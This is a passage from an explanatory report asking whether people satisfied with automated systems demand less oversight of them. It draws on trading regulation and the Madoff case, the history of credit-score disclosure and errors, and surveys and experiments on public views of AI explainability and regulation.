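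By then the SEC had already removed names, addresses and other personal details from the audit trail. This protects investors if someone steals the data, but it leaves investigators partly dependent on the electronic blue sheets to learn who was behind a trade. Under the SEC's proposal of 20 November 2026, the agency would take over the system and Congress would pay for it. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

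The audit trail monitors the firms that pay for it, so some of them may want it to be weaker. But several say they would accept it if somebody else paid. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists Citadel and SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade group, among the supporters of public funding. SIFMA also welcomed the November proposal in Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). These firms are protecting their budgets, and sometimes their clients' privacy. Nothing in the dispute suggests that ordinary investors oppose the system because they are happy with the market.

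### Madoff's contented clients

Bernard Madoff's clients were also happy with good results from a method they could not see, though he was running a fraud rather than an algorithm. He told them he bought shares in large companies and used options to limit losses, and refused to explain much more. He reported gains of around 10% a year with hardly a losing month, an even smoother record than Lo's simulated fund. In fact, he made no trades for them and paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist.

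The SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, investigated how the agency had missed Bernard Madoff's fraud and reported in August 2009. The SEC had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and carried out three examinations and two investigations. Its staff caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations. They drafted a letter asking an outside body for his trading data but didn't send it because they thought the data would take too long to review. Kotz concluded that the data would have exposed the fraud. He found no evidence that staff had gone easy on Madoff because of financial ties, and mostly blamed inexperience and poor planning.

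Satisfaction played some part, because contented clients had no reason to complain and the warnings had to come from others. The most persistent critic was Harry Markopolos, whose employer had asked him to match Madoff's returns. He worked out that the options market was too small for the strategy Madoff described. In 2003, employees at Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm with money in Madoff's fund, expressed similar doubts in emails. The firm withdrew some of its money but did not alert the SEC, whose examiners found the emails by chance during a routine inspection.

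But the warnings did reach the SEC, and its staff failed to follow them up. Markopolos was suspicious of Madoff's record because it was so good. The failed inspections may also have made clients more satisfied, since Madoff could tell them the SEC had examined his business and found nothing.

### Explanations other than satisfaction

A lack of data explains much of what went wrong before 2010. After the flash crash, the agencies took almost five months to produce their final report, and an SEC staff member later said they had mostly analysed trading minute by minute because they couldn't reconstruct it to the millisecond. Regulators who can't reconstruct a crash afterwards are unlikely to see one coming. Satisfaction and a lack of data can overlap as explanations, since a satisfied regulator might be slow to ask for better data. But the SEC proposed the audit trail on 26 May 2010, only 20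 days after the crash, and such a long and technical proposal must have been in preparation already.

Split jurisdiction also mattered. The crash began in futures, which the CFTC oversaw, but its strangest effects were in shares, which the SEC oversaw. The agencies had recognised this general problem in 2009, and their plans to coordinate led to the joint committee that received their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

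Complexity explains Knight's case even better. Its own staff, with full access to the code, couldn't find the fault in 45 minutes and made it worse by trying. An outside inspector would have had little chance of spotting an unused function on one of eight servers. But the missing safeguards were simple. A second technician could have checked the update, and an automatic limit could have stopped the orders.

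There is little evidence on lobbying. Trading firms tried to influence the rules, as Hudson River Trading's letter shows, but the market access rule went from proposal to adoption in ten months. Legis1 reports that the American Securities Association spent $160,000 over two quarters of 2026 on lobbying that included the audit trail. That is tiny compared with the audit trail's budget of about $156 million for the year, but the figure excludes lawsuits and other firms' spending.

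People's satisfaction is clearest in how they measured the market. Vanguard counted savings on trading costs, and the SEC's release emphasized speed. Both are fair measures of an ordinary day, but neither would have revealed that buyers could disappear within minutes. The good results probably influenced which risks people looked for, even though they didn't stop people from looking. Vanguard's letter is the closest example in this history of a satisfied customer defending the system, but defending lower costs for its investors doesn't necessarily mean it opposed oversight.

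The reason the SEC's broader review faded after the crash is less clear. SEC commissioner Michael Piwowar said in a December 2013 speech that the agency had "effectively abandoned" it (Flanagan, 2014, *Equity Market Structure Review Takes Shape*). Prices had recovered within half an hour and exchanges had cancelled the worst trades, so few investors had lasting losses, which may have reduced the pressure to continue. But Congress had also passed a large financial reform law in July 2010, with more than 90 provisions that required new SEC rules, and an overworked agency might have dropped the review however investors felt.

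## Did credit scoring escape scrutiny because it seemed to work?

Investors who benefited from trading programs could also lose money when one failed. With credit scoring, lenders buy the scores and decide whether they work, but the people scored are loan applicants, who don't choose the formula and for decades couldn't see their scores. If satisfaction weakens oversight, it should have done so here, because lenders had good reason to be satisfied and much of the harm fell on applicants.

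### How a score works

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to repay what they borrow. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) explains how companies build one. They take a large sample of credit records from one date and check who fell at least 90 days behind on a loan or went bankrupt over the next 18 to 24 months. A statistical program finds the facts in the earlier records that best distinguish these people from the majority who did neither, and a typical formula uses eight to fifteen of these facts. The company then tests the formula on records it had set aside.

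The usual method, logistic regression, estimates the logarithm of the odds that someone will repay. Adding to that logarithm multiplies the odds, so each fact about a borrower can add or subtract a fixed number of points. Suppose every 20 points doubles the odds. If people who score 620 have odds of 10 to 1, about 9% of them will default. People who score 660 then have odds of 40 to 1, and about 2.4% will default. A missed payment that lowers a score by 40 points would move someone from 660 to 620.

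The most widely used American credit score, Fair Isaac's FICO score, runs from 300 to 850. Fair Isaac attributes about 35% of the score's predictive accuracy to payment history, 30% to debt, 15% to the length of a person's credit history, and 10% each to the types of credit they use and to new credit. The company doesn't publish the formula.

Fair Isaac's own figures show that the score separates groups well. About 40% of new accounts went bad among people who scored below 520, compared with under 1% among those who scored 760 or more. But about 60% of the accounts in the lowest group did not go bad, so a lender that turned away everyone in that group would avoid many defaults and also refuse more good payers than bad ones.

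### What lenders and borrowers gained

Before scoring, loan officers judged each application from experience, which was slow, and two officers could reach different decisions about the same person. The Federal Reserve cites estimates that automated systems cut mortgage decisions from several weeks to a few minutes and saved as much as $1,500 per loan. In a controlled test at a large credit card issuer, scoring led to 15% more approvals than human judgement, with a default rate 11% lower after two years. St. John (2003), a Fair Isaac executive, told the Senate that with scoring, "more people get credit, they get it faster, and it’s more affordable".

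The evidence that credit scoring gave more people access to credit is weaker than the evidence that it made lending decisions faster and more accurate. Borrowing did become more widespread between 1983 and 2004, but over the same period computers got cheaper, courts and states relaxed limits on interest rates, and banks gained the freedom to operate across state lines. The Federal Reserve concluded that scoring had probably helped, but it found only limited direct evidence of this and no clear sign that scoring had especially helped groups who had previously borrowed less.

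Scoring was also supposed to reduce prejudice. A loan officer can favour a member of the same club or mark down an applicant because of race, perhaps without realizing it. A formula gives the same score to everyone with the same record, and by law it can't use race, sex or religion. It could still use a proxy for race, so the Federal Reserve tested for this by building its own formula and recalculating the weights using people of a single race. The scores hardly changed, which suggests that no factor in the formula served mainly as a proxy.

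A similar test for age did find an effect. The length of someone's credit history partly reflects their age, and including it made older people's scores slightly lower and younger people's somewhat higher. Recent immigrants had lower scores than their repayment justified, apparently because their short American records looked like those of young people. Black and Hispanic people had lower scores on average than white and Asian people, and Black borrowers repaid less reliably than others with the same score. The researchers lacked data on wealth and employment that might have explained such gaps. Their sample was also too small to test their formula on new people. Calvin Bradford criticised the study in a commentary published alongside *Credit Scoring and Its Effects on the Availability and Affordability of Credit*, a journal article by the Federal Reserve's economists.

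### Open files, closed scores

Congress regulated credit reporting early, passing the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, after Fair Isaac's first scoring system in 1958. The act governs who may see the files that credit agencies keep on people's debts and payments, and lets people see their own files and dispute mistakes. But it did not entitle them to see their scores, because an agency calculates a score when a lender asks for one and doesn't keep it in the file.

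The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires scoring systems that consider age to be "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound". This gave systems that met the standard an advantage, because lenders that relied on human judgement had less freedom to consider age. Examiners who checked banks' compliance with consumer law also reviewed their scoring systems.

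Credit scores became much more important to ordinary people during the 1990s. In the middle of the decade, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many American mortgages from lenders, recommended that lenders use them. By 2000, around three-quarters of mortgage decisions involved a score, but many borrowers still did not know that scores existed.

### E-Loan and Fair Isaac

In February 2000, the online lender E-Loan began showing people their FICO scores for free. Its chief executive, Chris Larsen, told a U.S. House hearing that September that more than 25,000 people looked up their scores in the first four weeks (*H.R. 2856—Fair Credit Full Disclosure Act*, 2000). In April, he said, the credit agencies cut off the service under pressure from Fair Isaac. E-Loan could still use scores to make lending decisions, provided it didn't show them to consumers.

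Fair Isaac's contracts with the agencies restricted disclosure, and it enforced them. Its spokesman, Craig Watts, told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that people should learn their scores only from a lender who was making a decision about them. He said a number without context would mislead people because scores could change by the hour and lenders used them differently. At the hearing, Fair Isaac's Cheryl St. John added that disclosure should not create opportunities for manipulation, and that trying to raise a score overnight could backfire.

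These arguments have some merit. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official agreed that a score without an explanation could confuse people, but she didn't think that justified keeping it secret. Manipulation is a problem if people can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, because the scores then predict repayment less well. People who raise their scores by paying bills on time aren't cheating anyone. The risk of manipulation is a reason to hide the exact formula, but E-Loan had shown people only their own scores and general advice.

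Fair Isaac retreated quickly. In May 2000, the California Senate voted 32 to 1 for a disclosure bill, and in June Freddie Mac called on the company and the agencies to make scores available to borrowers, according to *Credit score disclosure timeline, 1996-2005*. That month Fair Isaac published the list of factors it used. *Learning the Score* reports that California's law gave the industry until 1 July 2001 to provide scores. In March 2001, Fair Isaac began selling people their own scores for $12.95, with advice on how to improve them. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Closing in on a key to the consumer kingdom*, Watts said the company had only wanted to avoid giving people pieces of information that made no sense alone.

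Credit scoring may have escaped scrutiny because it seemed to work, but Fair, Isaac also had a product to sell. More than a year after the cutoff, the company still would not let E-Loan give FICO scores to anyone who asked. American Banker's *E-Loan Offers Free Credit Scores as Sub for Fair, Isaac* describes how E-Loan gave away another company's imitation instead.

In December 2003, Congress gave people nationwide the right to obtain their credit scores, usually for a fee, and a free credit report each year from each national agency. The same law required the Federal Reserve's study of scoring and a series of FTC studies of errors.

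### The approved and the refused

An approved applicant gets a loan within minutes and has no reason to ask how the formula works. Regulation B required lenders to send refused applicants a letter giving the main reasons, usually four when the lender had used a score, long before anyone had a right to see the score itself. But refused applicants get their letters separately and rarely know one another, so someone refused for a short credit history can't tell whether lenders using the same formula are refusing thousands of reliable immigrants for the same reason.

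The reasons in these letters describe the applicant's own debts and payments, so someone refused credit may well conclude that they are at fault. It is hard to know how common this is, because court records and complaint files only include people who blamed somebody else.

A lender, like an employer who screens job applications with software, doesn't see how the people it refused would have done, and it bears only a small part of the harm from refusing them. Another lender may accept some of them, and their later payments then appear in the agencies' records. For the others, there is no record of whether they would have repaid. The Federal Reserve cites industry estimates that 35 to 50 million Americans had no credit record, or too little in it for a reliable score.

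Some approved applicants also lose out without knowing it. Larsen told Congress that a car buyer with a score of at least 720 could borrow at 7.5%, while one with a score below 680 would pay over 10%. On a five-year loan of $15,000, the second buyer pays at least $1,090 more in interest. In 2000, someone who accepted the more expensive loan had no right to know that a score was the reason, though the 2003 law required lenders to notify many such borrowers. The FTC official said that some people with fairly high scores had taken loans meant for risky borrowers. They may have been happy with these loans even though they were paying too much.

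### Errors in the files

Even a sound formula produces a wrong score when the credit file is wrong. At the 2000 hearing, a congresswoman cited a consumer group's finding that 70% of credit reports contained errors. That figure included trivial mistakes, so it was weak evidence of how many people were harmed.

The FTC's 2012 study measured the consequences. According to CRM Buyer's *FTC Finds Consumer Credit Reports Rife With Errors*, 1,001 volunteers reviewed 2,968 of their credit reports with a trained helper. They then used the legal process open to everyone to dispute any error that could affect their credit. Fair Isaac recalculated the scores, and the FTC compared the reports from before and after the disputes. Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports* summarises the findings.

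| | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Took part | 1,001 | 100% |
| Found an error that might matter | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk category | 52 | 5% |

Critics of the industry can quote the 26%, while defenders can point out that only about 2% of the individual reports had an error serious enough that correcting it would move someone to a better category. The 5% is the most useful figure, because one bad report is enough to leave a person with an expensive loan. If that rate held for the about 225 million people with records at each national agency, more than 11 million of them would have been in the wrong category.

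The volunteers may not have been typical. The study also probably missed many mistakes in borrowers' favour, because people have little reason to dispute an error that helps them. And it tested only the data that went into the formula. An accurate file can still get an unfair score, and no participant could have found that by reading a report.

The FTC study shows why a lack of complaints is weak evidence that credit reports are accurate. Participants had the right to see their files and dispute mistakes before the FTC contacted them, yet a fifth of them got a report changed once someone went through it with them.

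### Explanations in Europe

European courts have gone further than American law in requiring explanations. In Germany, a lender refused a man credit because of his score from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. He asked for the logic behind the score and for his data to be deleted, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. Such an applicant could easily end up with no answer, because the agency could say the bank had made the decision and the bank could say it didn't know the formula.

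The EU's highest court closed that gap in December 2023. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders give the score a determining role. EU data protection law prohibits such decisions in principle but allows exceptions, and the court left German judges to decide whether one applied.

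The second case was about a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The agency would not adequately explain the assessment.

In February 2025, the court ruled that the agency had to tell her which of her data it had used and how, clearly enough for her to challenge the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) suggests telling people how much the outcome would have changed with different data, and says that handing over an algorithm would not be clear enough. An agency that claims a trade secret can no longer decide alone what to disclose. It has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the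 customer may see. Trade secrecy can still limit what the public learns.

SCHUFA has since introduced a simpler score, which it calls the world's first completely transparent one. PwC Legal reports that the new score uses twelve criteria instead of about 250 data points, and that people with no payment problems automatically get 264 out of 999 points. Consumers and companies now see the same number. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that around 25% of companies have switched from its old industry scores. SCHUFA expects about half of all customers to use the new one by the end of 2026.

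People were still unhappy with the score after it was published. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) describes complaints from people whose ratings dropped from excellent or very good to "good", "acceptable" or worse, although their finances had not changed. The old and new scales aren't comparable, so some of these people may have lost only a more favourable label. But they could see that something had changed, which most people could not do under the old system.

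EU countries must apply the rules of a new consumer credit directive from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* explains that someone whom a lender assesses automatically can ask for human involvement, an explanation and a review of the decision.

### Who checks the formula?

The credit industry was clearly regulated, but its commercial formulas mostly escaped independent testing. Law and secrecy explain that better than satisfaction does.

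For its 2007 study, the Federal Reserve considered auditing the main commercial credit scoring formulas for effects on different groups. This required knowing the race and sex of the people in the samples that companies had used to build the formulas. But the law generally bars lenders from collecting this information except for mortgages, and the companies had removed names and Social Security numbers from their samples. Rules meant to prevent discrimination and protect privacy made it very difficult to test for discrimination. The researchers instead matched 301,536 anonymous credit records to demographic data from the Social Security Administration and built their own formula.

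The researchers could test credit scores even though the formulas were trade secrets. The matched records included two commercial scores, so they could check how well each one predicted repayment in different groups. This kind of test requires the scores, the outcomes and the relevant facts about the people. The formula would help to explain any problem they found, though.

Success did matter in some ways. Lenders had adopted scoring so widely, and so long ago, that by 2007 there was little left to compare it with. The legal standard also made good prediction a large part of a lender's defence. A lender could be liable for disparate impact if it used a rule that applied to everyone but hurt a protected group more, unless it had a sufficient business reason. The Federal Reserve thought a statistically sound formula would probably have such a reason, although a lender could still be liable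 if another formula would have worked as well with less harm.

There is much less evidence that satisfied people resisted oversight. Larsen called credit scores "a very effective measure of consumer creditworthiness" in the same testimony where he asked Congress to force their disclosure. Freddie Mac and the National Association of Realtors, whose members benefit from faster mortgages, also supported disclosure. The main resistance came from Fair Isaac and the credit agencies, which had a product to protect. But the subcommittee's chairwoman, Marge Roukema, complained that most of the industry seemed to assume credit scores were flawless. That assumption may have made lenders slow to ask questions, but they also had commercial reasons not to.

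Borrowers' long silence is also weak evidence that they were satisfied. Larsen said that many people who used E-Loan's service had not known they had a score, and people can't demand to see a score they don't know exists.

The United States recently gave up one way of checking the results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now enforces Regulation B at many lenders, will no longer use disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). KPMG (2026) attributes the change to presidential orders and to the bureau's view that the act does not cover unintentional effects. NCLC, a group of consumer lawyers, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the change badly weakens enforcement. PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit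 Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* reports that lenders supported it, but none of these accounts attributes the change to satisfied borrowers.

The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and did not amend the duty to give reasons for a refusal, so an American turned down by an algorithm should still get a letter explaining why. But each letter explains only one refusal. To find out whether a formula refuses one group unfairly often, somebody has to compare the results for thousands of people.

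## Do people want less oversight of AI when it performs well?

Most people know about AI, unlike the borrowers who had never heard of credit scores, and researchers have asked them directly what they want from it. In some experiments, researchers varied an AI's accuracy and asked people how much they cared about understanding it. Pollsters have also compared the views of frequent AI users with those of people who never use it.

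### Explanations from accurate machines

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reported seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers asked how important it was for an AI to be explainable, meaning that people could know and understand how it reached its decisions. In the first study, 170 people were told to assume that the AI performed accurately, and rated the importance of explainability for twenty uses of AI from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising photos. Representative samples of Americans and Britons later gave average ratings of about 3.7.

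Another study tested whether people care less about explanations when an AI works better. 261 Americans considered AIs that made decisions such as who gets a flu vaccine, with an accuracy of 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%. They rated explanations as slightly less important for the more accurate versions, but the average rating was at least 3.72 at every level. Everyone rated all four versions, which probably drew attention to the differences in accuracy, so the effect may be even smaller in ordinary life. However, most people would still worry about an AI that gets one decision in ten wrong. The researchers stopped at 90% because few models did better at the time, so their results may not apply to a system that fails once in 10,000 uses.

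Nussberger and colleagues gave 1,344 Americans a slider with a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" AI at one end and the reverse at the other. On average, people favoured accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. They leaned further towards accuracy when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, even though these were the conditions in which people had rated explanations as most important. Perhaps people want both accuracy and explanations more when a decision matters, but want accuracy most. However, the effects of stakes and scarcity in this study were too small (0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations) to support strong conclusions.

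The slider also made accuracy hard to reject, because one end represented an AI that was "not at all accurate", which would be useless however well it explained itself. The instructions defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, and the researchers concede that the word "mistakes" may have pushed people towards accuracy.

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for answers that people gain without understanding them. Relying on such answers can be risky. For example, a drug may work for reasons nobody knows, and then turn out to be dangerous when a doctor prescribes it with another drug. Similarly, a hospital might use one AI to diagnose patients and another to decide who gets a scarce treatment, without anyone understanding how the two interact.

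### Hospitals, employers and courts

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries in England that spent five days on a similar choice in 2019. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population. The jurors questioned expert witnesses and then voted on which of three AI systems to use in each of four situations. The table gives the two juries' combined votes.

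| | Less accurate than experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

For medical decisions, nearly all jurors chose the more accurate system, which gave no explanation. One group wrote about kidney transplants, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". For hiring and criminal justice, about three-quarters of jurors accepted a less accurate system to get at least a partial explanation.

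Jurors who wanted explanations said these would help people improve their future prospects and help humans find and correct biases in the system. This fits the pattern of votes, since a rejected job applicant who learns that she lacked a qualification can go and get it, but a stroke patient can do little with an explanation of how software read the scan. With only 36 jurors, the percentages are rough, and the two juries disagreed about hiring. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose the middle option, while Manchester's votes split evenly between all three. But the medical votes were so lopsided that a larger jury would probably have reached the same conclusion.

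Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, found a weaker version of the same pattern among 468 people online. Participants imagined choosing one of three systems for an organisation: one 75% accurate and fully transparent, one 85% accurate and partly transparent, and one 95% accurate and not transparent. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.7 to 1.9 times as high in medicine as in hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. But the setting and the other factors the researchers varied explained only about 4% of the differences between people's choices.

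People who generally trust automated systems were more likely to choose the accurate system that explained nothing, while people who enjoy exploring technology in depth more often wanted transparency. This is some evidence that trusting people ask for less insight into how a system works. But generally trusting machines is different from being satisfied with a particular one, and these people were getting fewer errors in exchange for giving up explanations.

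### Explanations and oversight

Wanting an explanation is only a rough proxy for wanting oversight. If an AI turns someone down for a loan, they may get a clear explanation and still have no way to change the decision. Conversely, patients take medicines whose workings they can't explain, partly because a regulator required trials. A juror who chose the unexplained stroke system might also have wanted the health service to test it every month and withdraw it if it got worse, but jurors had no way to say so in the vote.

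Another problem with using these experiments as evidence about oversight is that the researchers told participants how accurate each system was. Outside an experiment, somebody has to measure a system's accuracy, and keep measuring it as the patients and the software change. People who chose the most accurate system were relying on such measurement, whether or not they thought about it.

Explanations do sometimes make oversight easier, as the jurors who worried about bias realised. Nussberger and colleagues mention a Covid-19 vaccine programme that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that somebody had written by hand. If the public expects algorithms to be incomprehensible, officials can use that excuse even when it is false.

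### Good outcomes and fair procedures

Much older research in psychology examines whether people who get what they want care how they got it. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed results from 45 samples of people, including workers whose employers had frozen their pay or introduced drug tests. The fairness of the procedure usually affected people's reactions more when the outcome was bad. In one experiment, participants did clerical work, and those who were both paid and treated unfairly stole the most money. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average effect size because the studies measured such different reactions, from theft to loyalty.

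*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) found the same pattern in people's judgements of algorithms. The paper reports nine online surveys of about 4,200 Americans in all. Participants read short descriptions of a company's program making a decision, such as whether to hire someone or pay an insurance claim, and rated the decision's legitimacy from −100 to 100.

| | No safeguard mentioned | Right to appeal to a review board |
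|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 33 | 36 |
| Bad outcome | −4 | 18 |

A right of appeal raised people's ratings of a decision by about 22 points after a bad outcome. After a good outcome it raised them by less than three, which Martin and Waldman treat as no effect. This is probably the best experimental support for the idea that people value safeguards less when things go well. But an appeal is of no use to someone who has just got the job, so they could reasonably rate the decision no higher for allowing one and still want everyone to have the right. Different people also rated the decisions with and without an appeal, so the two sets of ratings aren't perfectly comparable.

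An audit would have been a better test, because it can protect people who don't know that anything is wrong. Martin and Waldman included a yearly independent audit for bias, and it made little difference. Telling people about the audit, rather than only that a computer had made the decision, lowered the average rating by three points in one survey and raised it by three in another. Perhaps people don't know what such audits involve, or hearing about an audit for bias makes them suspect bias.

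People evidently care how a system reaches its results, even when the outcomes are good. When participants learned that a program had partly based its decision on race, the average rating of decisions with good outcomes fell from 33 to −34. But the participants knew this only because the researchers told them, and someone happy with an opaque system would usually not know what it based its decisions on.

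### What heavy users say about regulation

Surveys about government regulation bear more directly on oversight. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each, with results grouped by how often people had used AI in the past month. Heavy users had used it many times or almost every day, and light users between once and a few times. The table shows the percentage of each group who said the government had done too little, about the right amount or too much to regulate AI.

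| | Too little | About right | Too much | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **June–July 2026** | | | | |
| Heavy users | 63% | 29% | 6% | 483 |
| Light users | 70% | 21% | 8% | 583 |
| Non-users | 71% | 15% | 13% | 253 |
| **February–March 2026** | | | | |
| Heavy users | 60% | 34% | 5% | 546 |
| Light users | 70% | 21% | 8% | 585 |
| Non-users | 67% | 18% | 14% | 195 |

Heavy users of AI were the least likely to say that the government had done too much to regulate it, and said so less than half as often as people who didn't use AI at all. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people who benefit from AI resented oversight of it. Heavy users differed mainly in being more content with the current amount of regulation. That gives some support to the milder claim that satisfied people ask for less oversight, but the difference is small, and more than 60% of heavy users still wanted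 more regulation.

Because the groups are small, the gap of 8 percentage points between the shares of heavy users and non-users who said "too little" in the June and July survey has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it may be due to chance. The 14-point gap in "about right" is well above its margin of error of about 8 points. Answers differed much more by party than by use, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans in the same survey saying that the government had done too little.

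Respondents' optimism about AI also made more difference to their answers than their use of it did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) divides respondents to the first survey by the effect they expected AI to have on the country over the next ten years. Of those who expected a very negative effect, 83% said that the government had done too little. Of those who expected a very positive one, 43% said too little and 53% said about the right amount, so at most about 4% thought the government had gone too far. This second group had only about 90 people, so the 43% and 53% could each easily be wrong by ten points or more.

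Optimists may want less regulation because AI has worked well for them. But they may also be optimistic because they think the existing rules are adequate, or they may be disproportionately Republican, and Republicans are less keen on regulation. In the summer survey, 22% of Republicans expected a positive effect from AI, compared with 15% of Democrats.

Heavy users of AI want rules only slightly less than other people do, partly because many of them aren't especially hopeful about AI. In the summer, 29% of heavy users expected it to be good for the country and 29% expected it to be bad. Almost the same share of heavy users (69%) and non-users (68%) thought that AI would harm personal privacy and data security.

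People can find AI useful and still worry about its effect on society. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and roughly six in ten of those users said the tools helped their productivity. But across all adults, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, and only 16% expected a positive one. Younger adults use AI more than older ones, yet those under 30 were the most pessimistic. This fits Culpepper and Thelen's distinction between what people want as consumers and what they want as citizens, except that here many people seem to hold both views at once.

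Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a similar mixture from a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Among people who used AI every day, 48% were worried about it, compared with 50% of all adults. Overall, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Fewer than one in ten would let an AI make final decisions about hiring, loans, parole, college admission or priority for a medical procedure without human supervision. This last question is about oversight itself, so it is more useful here than the questions about explanations. But the survey used a non-random online panel, so its percentages are less reliable than Pew's or Annenberg's.

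There is even some evidence that frequent AI users care more about safety. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed about 1,800 people each in Germany and the United States in March 2024. They asked how important measures to prevent illegal, dangerous or harmful content were when choosing an AI service. In Germany, people who used AI more often rated such measures as clearly more important. In the United States, experience with AI made little difference. This is weak evidence about regulation, because a person can want a safer product without wanting a law.

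### Who becomes a heavy user

People who already like AI are more likely to choose to use it, so it is hard to tell whether using a good system changes anyone's mind about oversight.

Suppose 100 people like AI and 50% of them want more regulation of it, while another 100 dislike AI and 80% of them want more regulation. New AI tools arrive, and 80 of the people who like AI and 20 of those who dislike it become heavy users. If nobody changes their mind about regulation, 56% of heavy users will want more of it, compared with 74% of everyone else. A pollster would find an 18-point gap, even though the tools' performance had no effect on anyone's views.

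Annenberg's gap was smaller than that, so selection could explain all of it. But selection can also hide an effect. According to Rutgers, 31% of employed adults say their job requires them to use AI, so some heavy users are reluctant. If those users are unhappy with AI, they may want more regulation, which would make heavy users as a group look less content than willing users are.

Knowledge could also hide an effect of heavy use on support for oversight. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that those who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 91% of heavy users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53% of non-users. Heavy use might therefore make people more relaxed about AI, which would lower their support for regulation, and better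 informed, which would raise it.

Using AI may not teach people much about it. Rutgers asked people to judge whether twelve statements about AI were accurate. Daily users averaged 49% correct, compared with 48% for the whole sample, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics. Their confidence may affect their support for oversight more than their knowledge does, because people who think they understand a system may see less need for someone else to check it.

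Survey answers are also noisy. Most of Annenberg's respondents took part in both surveys, and the correlation between their two answers about how often they used AI was 0.66. Some had changed their habits, but others had probably remembered the month differently. If a survey puts some people in the wrong group, the groups will look more alike than they are.

An experiment could avoid most of these problems. Researchers could give randomly chosen people a more reliable AI model for a few months, give others a less reliable one, and then ask everyone about regulation. Annenberg could also compare people whose use rose with people whose use fell among the 1,241 it interviewed twice. This would remove the influence of anything that stayed the same, such as age or a long-standing suspicion of government.

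### Did demand fall as AI improved?

AI use grew quickly between 2024 and 2026, and the models became much more capable. Rutgers found that the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in summer 2026. In Pew's surveys, chatbot use rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though Pew changed the wording of the question. If good performance greatly reduced the demand for oversight, support for regulation should have been falling sharply by then.

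In Annenberg's two surveys of 2026, the share of people who said the government had done too little about AI rose from 65% to 68%. Among those who took part both times, it rose by 3.4 points, with a confidence interval from −0.3 to 7.1. In February, Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

Although these opinions held steady, opinions about data centres changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to building them nearby rose by 12 points between the two surveys, to 61%. It rose by the same amount among heavy AI users, from 48% to 60%. These users rely on data centres every day, but they were almost as opposed to having one nearby as people who never used AI, so their dependence on AI did not make them defend everything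 its suppliers wanted to do.

Still, the test over time is weaker than it looks. Annenberg's respondents did not use AI more in the second survey than in the first, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. We therefore can't infer the effect of growing use from the lack of change in their views. Four months is also a short time for habits to change anyone's politics.

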